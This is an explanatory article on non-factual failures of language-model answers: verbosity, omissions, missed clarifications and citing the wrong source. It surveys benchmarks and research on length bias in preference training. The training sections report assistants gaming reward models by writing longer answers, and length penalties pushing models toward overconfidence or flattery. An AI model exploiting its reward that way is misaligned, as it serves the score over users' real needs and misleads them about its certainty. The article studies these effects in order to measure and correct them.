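# How language models fail when their answers are correct: excess length, omissions and use of the wrong context

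## How can a correct answer still fail its reader?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chat assistants, coding agents and many company help desks run on LLMs. Research on LLM reliability has mostly dealt with false statements, which the field calls hallucinations. But an answer with no false statements can still fail its reader. It may make the main point hard to find, leave out an important condition, fail to account for something the user forgot to mention, or be based on the wrong part of a document. Faults of this kind are called non-factual failures.

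Take an invented company with staff in Ireland and Portugal, and an assistant that answers questions from its leave policy. Under clause 4.2, employees in Ireland may carry up to five unused days of annual leave into the next year, and employees in Portugal up to eight. Under clause 4.3, the request has to reach the personnel department by 30 November. Clause 7.3 is about study leave, and happens to contain the same two numbers and the same date. An employee asks how much unused annual leave they can carry over. The assistant might give any of these answers:

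| | Answer |
|---|---|
| Good | Up to five days if you work in Ireland, up to eight if you work in Portugal. Send your request to personnel by 30 November (clauses 4.2 and 4.3). |
| Padded | Great question! Many people start thinking about unused leave towards the end of the year. The amount depends on where you work: up to five days in Ireland, up to eight in Portugal. In other words, the limit differs between the two countries. Your request must reach personnel by 30 November, so keep that date in mind (clauses 4.2 and 4.3). A word with your manager can make planning easier. I can also draft the request for you. |
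| No deadline | Up to five days if you work in Ireland, up to eight if you work in Portugal (clause 4.2). |
| One country | Employees in Ireland can carry over up to five days. Send your request to personnel by 30 November (clauses 4.2 and 4.3). |
| Wrong clause | Up to five days if you work in Ireland, up to eight if you work in Portugal. Send your request to personnel by 30 November (see clause 7.3). |

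Nothing in the table is false. Four of the answers are still worse than the good one, each for a different reason.

The padded answer suffers from verbosity, meaning text beyond what a correct, clear and sufficient answer needs. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) offers a baseline for judging this, the minimal sufficient answer, which is the shortest response that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. An answer is minimal if removing anything more would break it. "Great question!" can therefore be deleted, but "by 30 November" has to stay because the employee may lose the leave without it. Excess text takes time to read. It also costs money and uses electricity, because providers charge by the amount of text and the computing work grows with it.

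Length alone doesn't settle the matter, since a long reply to someone who wants the reasoning behind the policy may contain no verbosity at all. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* includes a model's description of how it grades wordiness, and the description runs along these lines. In that 2026 paper, the scale goes from 0 (too little to be useful) through 2 (about right) to 4 (filler), and a high-quality answer can still count as too wordy. (This is the model's account of its own grading, so it illustrates the concept and proves nothing about how the model really grades.)

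The answer with no deadline is an example of omission, where an otherwise correct answer leaves out something the user needed. Omission is harder on the reader than padding because nothing shows that anything is missing. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions about scientific papers and asked experts, mostly the papers' own authors, to find the faults. One question was how engineers had characterised some microphones before using them. The model correctly listed four kinds of measurement but left out the calibration settings, the equipment and the test conditions, and the experts judged that this would mislead a reader.

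For this reason the team keeps correctness and completeness apart, so an answer can have both, either one or neither. Readers also need to handle the two problems differently, checking a wrong answer against the source and asking for more detail when an answer is incomplete. In the second round of the study, eight of ten scientists complained without prompting that answers missed the main point, and eight complained of wordiness. The model was a small, old one (Mixtral 8x7B), so those counts are weak evidence about current assistants. One of the scientists raised a concern that applies better to current assistants. The scientists could spot the gaps because they had written the papers, but someone who hadn't read a paper closely would never know that a section was missing.

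The one-country answer helps an employee in Dublin but not one in Lisbon, and the employee didn't say where they work. The assistant could have asked. With only two countries it could also have covered both, as the good answer does, but covering twenty would be padding, and it would be better to ask. In its Model Spec, a public set of rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the nuisance of a question. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume they mean the city in New York and mention the assumption. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants", it should find out which team they mean, unless it already knows which one they follow.

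The last answer gives the right numbers but takes them from clause 7.3. That clause is a distractor, a passage that resembles the relevant one but does not answer the question. An employee who looks it up finds a rule about study leave and can't confirm the answer. If the company changes the annual-leave rule next year but not the study-leave rule, an assistant that reads the same clause will give the wrong answer.

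A correct answer can fail its reader by answering a different question. One of the scientists in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked how diffractive optics are made, and got a description of their properties and uses. The scientist said, "none of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked."

### Hallucination, refusal and disobedience

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as an output with at least one claim that is false according to a stated reference, which may be a document, a database or the world at large. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the term to confident errors, so that "I don't know" never counts as one. None of the answers about leave is a hallucination under either definition.

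In practice, researchers use the term "hallucination" more loosely. Kim and colleagues audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. In an older sense, which Liu and colleagues trace to research on summaries, a hallucination is any claim the source does not support, even if the claim is true. In their example, a model reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Whether that is a hallucination depends on whether the reply is checked against the passage or the world. The older sense would therefore include some correct answers that come from the wrong source, so readers have to check which sense a paper uses.

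Refusal is easier to separate, because a model that declines to answer gives no answer that could be padded or incomplete. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) treats refusal as a separate quality, which a system can fail by answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. Commey puts the faults of the leave example under helpfulness, where a technically correct answer may be incomplete, too wordy, or mistaken about what the user meant.

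The padded answer would have disobeyed the employee if he or she had asked for one sentence, but it breaks no instruction that anyone gave. *HalluScan* (2026) counts disobeyed instructions as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues separate the two because a model can have a correct picture of the world and still ignore the goal. Their usage seems better here, since under the other a true but overlong reply would count as a hallucination if someone had asked for a short one.

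Some correct answers that fail their readers are close to being false. If the one-country answer had begun "You can carry over up to five days", it would have been true for an Irish employee but misleading for a Portuguese one, who can carry over eight. A wrong citation is also close to a false claim. "See clause 7.3" is not a factual claim, but it would become a false one if it were reworded as "clause 7.3 covers annual leave".

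An omission can mislead a reader as much as a false statement can. OpenAI counts it as lying by omission when an assistant deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. An assistant that forgets to mention a deadline presumably does not do so deliberately, but that doesn't help the employee who writes to personnel in December. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that omissions in sensitive domains can do harm comparable to that of factual errors.

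Padding can introduce false statements. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and checked every claim. About 94.5% of claims were correct at 100 words, and 90.5% at around 500. The error rate was therefore 1.7 times as high in the longer biographies, which would contain eight or nine times as many false claims if the number of claims grows in proportion to length. The researchers suggest that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably and then uses less reliable ones. This is only indirect evidence about padding, because GPT-4o is an old model and the researchers requested the extra length. It applies to padding that makes claims, such as background and tips, and hardly at all to phrases like "Great question!".

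### How such an assistant works, and who grades it

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context is everything it is given before it answers (instructions, conversation, documents), and its context window is the most tokens it can take in at once. The model that Martin-Boyle and colleagues used had a window of about 8,000 tokens, so they gave it at most 60 sentences per question. Current windows are far larger, but a company's full set of documents can still exceed them.

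Hence retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection for passages and gives them to the model to answer from. It works in three steps:

1. Cut the documents into passages, and convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. Convert the question in the same way, and fetch the passages whose numbers lie closest to it.
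3. Put the question and those passages into the context, and let the model write the answer.

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a system on this pattern, with a second model that re-sorts the fetched passages before the last step. The leave example shows how the steps can go wrong. If the first step cuts the policy between clauses 4.2 and 4.3, the search may fetch the number of days without the deadline. The search may also fetch clause 7.3, which lies close to the question because it uses nearly the same words as clause 4.2.

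The model also has parametric memory, which is what it learned in training and can state without a document. Commey gives the example of a system that retrieves a text on Shakespeare mentioning only *Hamlet* and is then asked who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. It answers correctly from memory, but the reader cannot verify the answer from the text.

Preference training strongly influences how a model phrases its answers and how long they are. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and training then moves the model towards the preferred kind. In a common version, a separate model learns to predict these choices and gives each new answer a score, called the reward, which the assistant learns to raise. If the judges favour the longer of two equally good answers, the assistant learns to write long answers, a tendency called length bias.

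Models also do much of the grading after training. An LLM judge is a language model that scores answers or picks between them. Commey cites a test in which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another. A judge follows written instructions, which may not mention length. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) instructs its judge to assess whether an answer addresses the question and is clear, complete, useful, relevant and logically structured. A judge using these criteria could mark the padded leave answer down for relevance, but none of them specifically covers brevity. Commey's sample prompt includes conciseness as a separate criterion.

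A rubric is more specific because it lists criteria, with points for each, for a single question. For the leave question, it might give two points for the limits in both countries, two for the deadline and one for the right clause. A rubric catches an omission only if its author anticipated the missing item.

### What an accuracy score checks

The simplest test compares an answer with a key. If the key for the leave question is "five days", all five answers get full marks because they all contain those words. Test designers like short keys because a program can check them. Leung and colleagues object that widely used RAG benchmarks therefore consist of multiple-choice or short factual questions, while real users want explanations, which fail in subtler ways. This mismatch can reverse a ranking. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a study of questions about COVID-19 research in which human annotators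 disliked a version of the system that did well on the standard scores, and experts preferred a version with lower scores.

A finer method splits the answer into single claims and checks each of them. Factual precision is the share of claims that are true, and again all five answers score 100%. The no-deadline answer would keep its 100% if it dropped Portugal too. To detect omissions one has to count from the other side, starting from the facts that a full answer would contain. Dejl and colleagues use the score

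$$S = \frac{|A_{\text{in}}|}{|A_{\text{in}}| + |A_{\text{out}}|}$$

where $A_{\text{in}}$ is the set of relevant facts that the answer covers and $A_{\text{out}}$ the set that it lacks. With three relevant facts (two limits and a deadline), the no-deadline answer scores two thirds. The one-country answer scores two thirds as well, although its trouble is a different one: the assistant never found out where the employee works. The score also depends on who draws up the list. Dejl and colleagues derive theirs from a set of texts that they assume to contain everything important, and a model then decides which facts are relevant.

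The padded answer scores perfectly on this count, with three facts out of three. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) has the same problem, because its main score leaves out any claims beyond a set number. It therefore reports verbosity separately, as the difference between the number of claims in the model's answer and the number in the reference answer. This measure would count the padded answer's advice about talking to a manager, but not its opening compliment, which contains no claim.

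None of these checks catches the wrong clause, because each compares the text of the answer with a set of facts without requiring anyone to open clause 7.3 and look for the rule.

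## How is excess length measured, and how common is it?

The good answer to the leave question has 29 words, the padded one 78, and the one that omits the deadline 19. Ranking them by word count, shortest first, would put the incomplete answer at the top. Measuring verbosity requires knowing how much text the question needed. One way is to write a minimal sufficient answer in advance and count only the words beyond its length. With the good answer as the baseline, the padded one has 49 words too many.

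### Questions with a one-line answer

Borisov and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea and called it YapBench, after the slang for talking too much. It has 304 prompts, each with a minimal sufficient answer as its baseline. They rewrote or dropped a prompt if reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimum. There are three categories:

- **A:** 60 prompts with almost no content, such as "help", "42" or a row of emoji. The baseline is a short request for clarification or a bare "OK."
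- **B:** 126 questions about a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*.
- **C:** 118 requests for one line of code or one command.

The score for prompt $i$ is

$$\text{YapScore}_i = \max(0,\; L_i - B_i)$$

where $L_i$ is the length of the model's answer and $B_i$ the length of the baseline. Both are in characters, because different models divide text into tokens differently. Hidden reasoning and formatting marks don't count. For the question about *1984* the baseline is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. The answer "The novel 1984 was written by George Orwell." has 44, so it scores 31. The answer "Orwell" scores 0 and not −7, since the formula gives no credit for going below the baseline.

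Subtracting the baseline's length works better here than dividing by it, because a tiny change in a very short baseline would change a ratio a great deal. For example, Borisov and colleagues give the freezing point of water as "0°C" in one place and "0" in another. Switching from the first baseline to the second would triple the ratio for any answer, but it changes the YapScore by only two characters.

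To sum up a model in one number, they take the median score in each category (the middle one when the scores are in order) and average the three medians. They call the result the YapIndex. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has medians of 81, 38.5 and 14.5:

$$\text{YapIndex} = \frac{81 + 38.5 + 14.5}{3} = 44.7$$

Because the index uses medians, a few very long answers barely affect it, so it reflects a model's typical behaviour but hides its longest answers. The index also weights the three categories equally, although category B has twice as many prompts as category A.

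The published ranking has 76 entries, which are 62 models plus second entries for 14 of them with a reasoning mode switched on. These are some of the results, in excess characters:

| Model | A: vague prompts | B: facts | C: one-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
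| Grok 4 (xAI) | 129 | 248 | 2 | 126.3 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.AI) | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from 2023, ranked first, and GLM-4.5 ranked last with an excess of well over 200 words. Still, there is little evidence that newer models are wordier. Among the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and YapIndex is 0.21, which means that release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. A correlation that weak could easily be chance. Some of the strongest models of late 2025 also did fairly well, with GPT-5.2 scoring 86.8 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 97. Reasoning modes had no consistent effect. Switching one on halved the index of DeepSeek V3.2 but tripled that of Qwen-Plus. The table ends with models from December 2025, and several of their developers have since released successors.

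The category scores are more informative than the index. GPT-5 adds less to a factual answer than any other model but a great deal to a vague prompt. Grok 4 adds almost nothing to a line of code and about 40 words to a fact, while GPT-4o does the opposite. So a model's wordiness depends heavily on what the user asks for, and the extra text differs too:

- On vague prompts, many models guess at a topic when they should ask. Given only "42", Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote about Douglas Adams, molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow and the baseball player Jackie Robinson. Given "1", DeepSeek V3.2 considered in its reasoning whether to ask what the user meant, then supplied facts about the number one.
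- On factual questions, models add background and caveats. DeepSeek V3.2 answered a question about who discovered penicillin with a history that runs to the Nobel Prize of 1945.
- On one-line code, the excess is mostly explanation and formatting. Asked for the command that shows the state of a code repository, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it, then explained the output, showed a sample and listed variations.

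The extra text costs a single user very little, but the cost matters to a company that answers millions of questions. At December 2025 prices, Gemini 2.5 Pro's excess text was the most expensive, at $2.71 per thousand prompts. The original GPT-4 also ranks among the ten most expensive, despite having the third-lowest YapIndex, because OpenAI charged so much per token.

YapBench doesn't check correctness because Borisov and colleagues consider its factual and coding prompts trivial for almost any assistant. That is reasonable, but a model could name the wrong capital of Australia, or return nothing, and still get a perfect score. The leave answer with no deadline would score 0, the same as the good one. The benchmark therefore favors the model with the shortest answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's first place doesn't make it the best assistant. The prompts are also all in English, with no earlier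 conversation.

### Excess on questions that people really asked

The YapBench prompts were chosen to need only a short answer, so they can't show how often models pad their answers to ordinary questions. In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled 363 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design computer chips. Each question had a human answer that the person asking had accepted. One of four models (including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1) also answered each question, and 19 engineers compared the human and model answers.

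The engineers found unnecessary background, summaries or digressions in 69.1% of the models' answers and 5.8% of the human ones. They found redundancy, usually several alternative solutions when one was enough, in 65.7% and 4.4% respectively. The problem was worst when users wanted new code and mildest when they wanted a concept explained.

These shares are probably somewhat too high. The engineers could see which answer came from a model, so they may have looked harder for padding in the model's answers, and a single needless paragraph was enough for an answer to count. But a gap of more than ten to one is too large to be explained by that alone. A second annotator relabelled part of the sample and agreed with the first 91.5% of the time.

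Despite the extra length, 49% of the model's answers failed to cover everything in the accepted answer, though Hu and colleagues point out that the accepted answer isn't always the only good one. The engineers still found the model's answer more readable in 58.3% of cases, against 35.1% for the human answer, which suggests that people can notice padding in an answer and still prefer to read it.

### What the extra text consists of

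A YapScore treats every extra character alike, whether it belongs to a useful warning or to "Great question!". Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, looked at the content instead. They first compared 12 models with reference answers, most of them written by people, on five collections of questions. On questions typed into the search engine Bing, for instance, the references averaged 23 tokens and GPT-4o mini's answers 128. Then two of the researchers went through 500 answers from ten models and marked each stretch of text as one of six kinds:

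| Kind of information | Example | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | "Paris", for the capital of France | 42% |
| Additional helpful information | Paris is a centre of art and culture | 21% |
| Irrelevant information | A remark about American recipes, when the user asked who discovered America | 18% |
| Explanation | The steps of adding 2 and 2 | 11.5% |
| Conversational text | "I hope that helps!" | 5% |
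| Redundant information | A closing summary of a short answer | The small remainder |

The 18% for irrelevant text came largely from Microsoft's Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3 families, which often kept generating long after they had answered. Phi-3-mini averaged more than 1,200 tokens on every collection, even where the reference answer was four tokens long. Most of the text in answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini was the minimal answer. The shares are therefore a poor guide to current assistants, but the six kinds remain useful.

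In the padded leave answer, "In other words, the limit differs between the two countries" is redundant, and the offer to draft the request is conversational. A developer could safely cut both kinds of text from every answer. The advice to talk to a manager is additional information that some employees might want, so whether to cut it depends on the reader.

Poddar and colleagues also found that about 19% of the answers didn't begin with the minimal answer. Usually some conversational text came first. Readers then have to search for the minimal answer, and a system that cut the text off early might remove it.

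This kind of analysis takes a lot of human work. The two researchers agreed reasonably well on the 50 answers they both marked, and disagreed mainly about what was redundant. When they gave GPT-4o the same task with detailed instructions, its labels matched theirs poorly (an F1 score of 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match).

### Measuring without a baseline

A company that wants to check its own assistant has no reference answers for the questions its customers send in. ConCISE, a measure from Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, needs none. A model shortens the answer in three ways: it writes a summary in new words, picks out the most relevant sentences, and deletes every word that isn't essential. The score is the average share of the original length that remains:

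$$\text{ConCISE} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{|S_1|}{|A|} + \frac{|S_2|}{|A|} + \frac{|S_3|}{|A|}\right)$$

where $|A|$ is the number of words in the answer and $|S_1|$, $|S_2|$ and $|S_3|$ are the lengths of the shortened versions. If an answer of 100 words shrinks to 40, 50 and 60 words, it scores 0.5. An answer that can't be shortened scores 1. (Ghafari and colleagues define the terms inconsistently, and on one reading of their definitions a high score would mean a wordy answer. Their results only make sense if a high score means a concise one.)

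The researchers tested ConCISE on answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o wrote a deliberately wordy version of each answer, and three people rated how concise the answers were. The rank correlation between ConCISE and the human ratings was 0.63 when GPT-4o did the shortening, and between 0.47 and 0.54 when three other models did it. When the researchers instead asked a model to rate conciseness from 0 to 10, the correlation was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. When asked which of two answers was more concise, a model agreed with people only 39% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, while ConCISE agreed with them at least 90% of the time.

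That last result is less impressive than it looks, because when one answer is an inflated copy of another, picking the shorter one would presumably work about as well. Ghafari and colleagues don't report that comparison. An answer full of facts that nobody asked for is a harder case. ConCISE checks that the shortened versions keep the meaning and every named person, place and date. If an answer to "42" mentions Douglas Adams and Jackie Robinson, the shortened versions would have to keep both, so the answer could look fairly concise although the user needed neither. Comparing it with a baseline such as "What do you need help with?" exposes the problem. Ghafari and colleagues also raise the opposite difficulty, that a model without knowledge of the rules can misclassify a legally required notice in a financial answer as padding.

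### Long answers to hard questions

A hard question may have no agreed minimal answer, and extra text may contain something the user needs. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions of US law, giving them tools to search the web and court decisions. Practising attorneys wrote each question, its reference answer and a rubric of about nine criteria. An answer passed only if it met every criterion and all its cited sources passed a check.

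The attorneys' reference answers average 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest answers, at about 2,320 words, more than four times the attorneys' average. Only GPT-5.4-mini, at about 350 words, wrote less than the attorneys. The extra length may not all be excess, because models with longer answers also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 across the 13 models.

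Drozdov and colleagues attribute this to ability. They say the stronger models happen to write more, and the extra words don't make their answers correct. Their best evidence is GPT-5.5, which passed 40% of the questions with answers of about 990 words. Sonnet wrote more than twice as much and passed 38.5%, a difference in pass rate that could be due to chance. Only Claude Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5.5, passing 42.9%. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the shortest answers and passed 12.6%, but it is a much weaker model, so its result doesn't show that brevity lowered its score.

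The researchers read the answers to the benchmark's five public questions and found that the models' extra text was mostly section headings, discussion of undisputed legal requirements, and background that the question didn't call for. The attorneys stated the rule and cited the authorities for it.

The comparison with the attorneys is a little unfair, because they also wrote the rubrics and knew which points would count. Their answers show that everything required fits into about 536 words, but not that someone who had to guess the criteria could have been so brief. When a model doesn't have the criteria, extra text may satisfy one more of them, and the grading doesn't penalise it unless it includes a bad citation. This could explain some of the correlation.

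An experiment on military planning suggests that some extra length improves responses. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models write planning briefs from packets of ten to twelve documents, once with a limit of 3,000 words and once without. A second model graded the briefs against requirements written by planning experts and deducted points for specified mistakes. A perfect brief would score 1. Without the limit, 18 of the 20 models scored higher, and the average score across all 20 rose by 0.098. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.26 with the limit and 0.70 without it. Because the same models wrote both sets of briefs, differences in ability can't explain the gain.

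OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised its score from 0.485 to 0.562 by writing three times as much, about 7,100 words instead of 2,300. Whether the extra length is excessive depends on the reader. A planner who must not miss anything may want the longer brief, but a commander with ten minutes to read would be worse off with it. The score reflects only what the brief contains, not how long it takes to read.

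More text doesn't guarantee a better answer, either. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on research reports about everyday and professional matters. Longer reports tended to score higher there too, but Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 scored 6.9 percentage points apart despite generating similar amounts of text.

When human experts graded the answers in one study, length had almost no relation to quality. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business experts write 413 questions about management decisions in Europe and grade six models' answers by hand. Across individual answers, length had a correlation of 0.09 with the experts' scores and 0.11 with the share of required points that an answer covered. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.7 for legal research, which relates the averages of whole models and so smooths out the differences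 between single answers. One of the experts' five scores was for communication, including conciseness, so length could lower an answer's score as well as raise it.

GPT-5.5 was by far the wordiest model in that test, although it had been among the briefest of the strong models on the legal questions. The conditions differed, since it searched for sources before submitting a final answer to the legal questions but had a single prompt and no tools for the business questions. Arnal and colleagues blame the length of its answers for its relatively poor marks in communication. It still came second overall, as it had in the legal test.

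## Why do models write more than is needed?

Researchers have found two causes of verbosity. Preference training can teach a model to write longer answers by rewarding them more, and models also tend to pad their answers when they are unsure. The evidence for the first cause is stronger, because researchers have changed the reward and seen answer length change with it.

### How training comes to reward length

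In the common form of preference training, a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people will choose, and the assistant then learns to write answers that score highly. A penalty keeps the assistant from becoming too different from the model it started as.

The reward model's training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the scores of two answers into the probability that a person prefers the first:

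$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of answers $y_1$ and $y_2$. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible. If people picked the longer answer somewhat more than half the time, the reward model can improve its fit by scoring long answers higher, without learning anything about their quality.

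Suppose a reward model gives the good leave answer 1.0 for quality and the padded one 0.8. The formula then predicts that 55% of people prefer the good answer. Now suppose the reward model has also come to add 0.01 for every word:

| Answer | Words | Quality | Length | Total | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 29 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.29 | 43% |
| Padded | 78 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.58 | 57% |

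The length term alone has made the padded answer the winner. In training, the assistant would gain 0.09 from the nine-word sentence about talking to a manager, and would gain as much from any other nine words. (A real reward model has no separate entry for length. It is a neural network whose scores happen to rise as answers get longer.)

### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect with a version of Meta's Llama model and three collections of choices between answers. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on a technical forum. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers, one of them from a prompt designed to make it worse.

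| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average answer before preference training | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average answer afterwards | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, the researchers grouped answers of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. If training had improved the content, rewards should have risen within the groups too. On WebGPT they hardly rose, so almost all of the gain came from longer answers. The figure for Stack is higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit.

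The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, LLM judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary preference training. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. Any preference the judges have for long answers can't fully explain these results, because when the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the WebGPT starting model, the answers were longer still but won only 48% of the time. Training on length seems to have made the answers more descriptive as well, perhaps because the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged mere repetition.

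Findings by Singhal and colleagues help explain why a reward model would rely so heavily on length when people picked the longer answer only 56% of the time. The model learned very little from most pairs, and in most of the pairs it learned easily, people had preferred the longer answer. When it was confidently wrong, people had usually preferred the shorter one.

Balancing the data so that long and short answers were preferred equally often had mixed results. On WebGPT it removed the correlation between length and reward, but the reward model then predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. It worked well on Stack, where the assistant's answers shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than before preference training, and judges preferred them to those of the ordinarily trained model 57% of the time.

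Length also grows under direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024), the preferred answers in the training conversations averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. The trained model wrote answers about twice that long.

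Although DPO has no separate reward model, one can calculate an implied reward from how much more likely training has made an answer:

$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the answer after training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ its probability before, and $\beta$ a constant that controls how far the model may drift. On the answers in the original data, this implied reward had little or no relation to length. On the new answers that the trained model wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward. A developer who checked only the original data would therefore have missed the bias.

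### Correcting the reward for length

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) proposed an early correction in *Loose lips sink ships*. They trained two reward models together, a main one and a much smaller one, and added noise to the small model's input so that it learned little beyond simple features such as length. The two models jointly predicted people's choices, which reduced the main model's need to rely on length. The researchers then discarded the small model and used the main one to train the assistant. In one test, answers averaged 513 tokens before any preference training, 689 after ordinary preference training and 586 with the correction, which therefore removed more than half of the growth.

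Park and colleagues changed the DPO formula instead. For each pair, their method minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $|y|$ the number of tokens and $\alpha$ the strength of the correction. The function $\sigma$ converts a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the chosen answer is longer, the last term accounts for part of the choice and the model learns less from that pair. If the chosen answer is shorter, the model learns more from it. Compared with uncorrected models that wrote answers of the same average length, the corrected ones improved their win rate by close to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports answers 10% to 40% shorter from another change to DPO, also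 with better performance.

The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three such corrections: dividing the reward by the length, training the reward model to ignore length, and estimating the effect of length afterwards and subtracting it. The first doesn't work when the reward is negative. A reward of −2 becomes −0.2 when divided by 10 words but −0.02 when divided by 100, so a bad answer would score better if it were longer.

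The other corrections don't always work either. In four tests in *One Bias After Another* (2026), researchers applied a correction to reward models that had already had training against length bias. The correlation between length and reward fell significantly in none of them, and in one it rose from 0.37 to 0.44. (Some correlation is legitimate, because a longer answer can be a better one.)

Even when a length correction shortens answers, it can make a model less accurate and more confident. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model with a recent reward model, subtracting a penalty for each token. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170 and left the model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test unchanged. But its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the confidence it expressed rose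 from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. None of this happened when the model was trained with the same reward without the penalty.

Their explanation is that suppressing one feature of the reward leaves others that training can still exploit. Hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models tend to score an unhedged answer higher anyway. This explains the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy, which doesn't obviously follow from a cut of 34 tokens.

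A length penalty might also favour flattery. When eight models replied to Reddit users who had behaved badly, the replies that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. In the training experiment, however, flattery didn't change measurably.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that estimates the effect of length across a large set of answers and subtracts it. The correction cut the average correlation between length and reward across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. However, this figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas an assistant in training can increase its reward only by choosing among answers to the same prompt. When answers to the same prompt were compared, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers to general requests. All five favoured longer answers to school mathematics problems, and the same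 four did so more strongly than before the correction.

The researchers then surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none had reported enough to show that the correction removed a bias without creating another. They also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can show this, because a correction with the same test results can succeed for one starting model and fail for another. A developer has to use the corrected reward to train a model, or at least to select its answers, and then measure accuracy, confidence and flattery as well as length.

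The assistants trained in these experiments were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, with about 7 billion parameters or fewer. The experiments show how length bias arises, but not how much of it remains in the products most people use.

### Padding when the model is unsure

Length bias doesn't explain why the same model answers one question in two words and the next in twenty. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) suggests that uncertainty is often the reason. People who don't know an answer tend to talk around it, and the paper calls similar behaviour in models "verbosity compensation".

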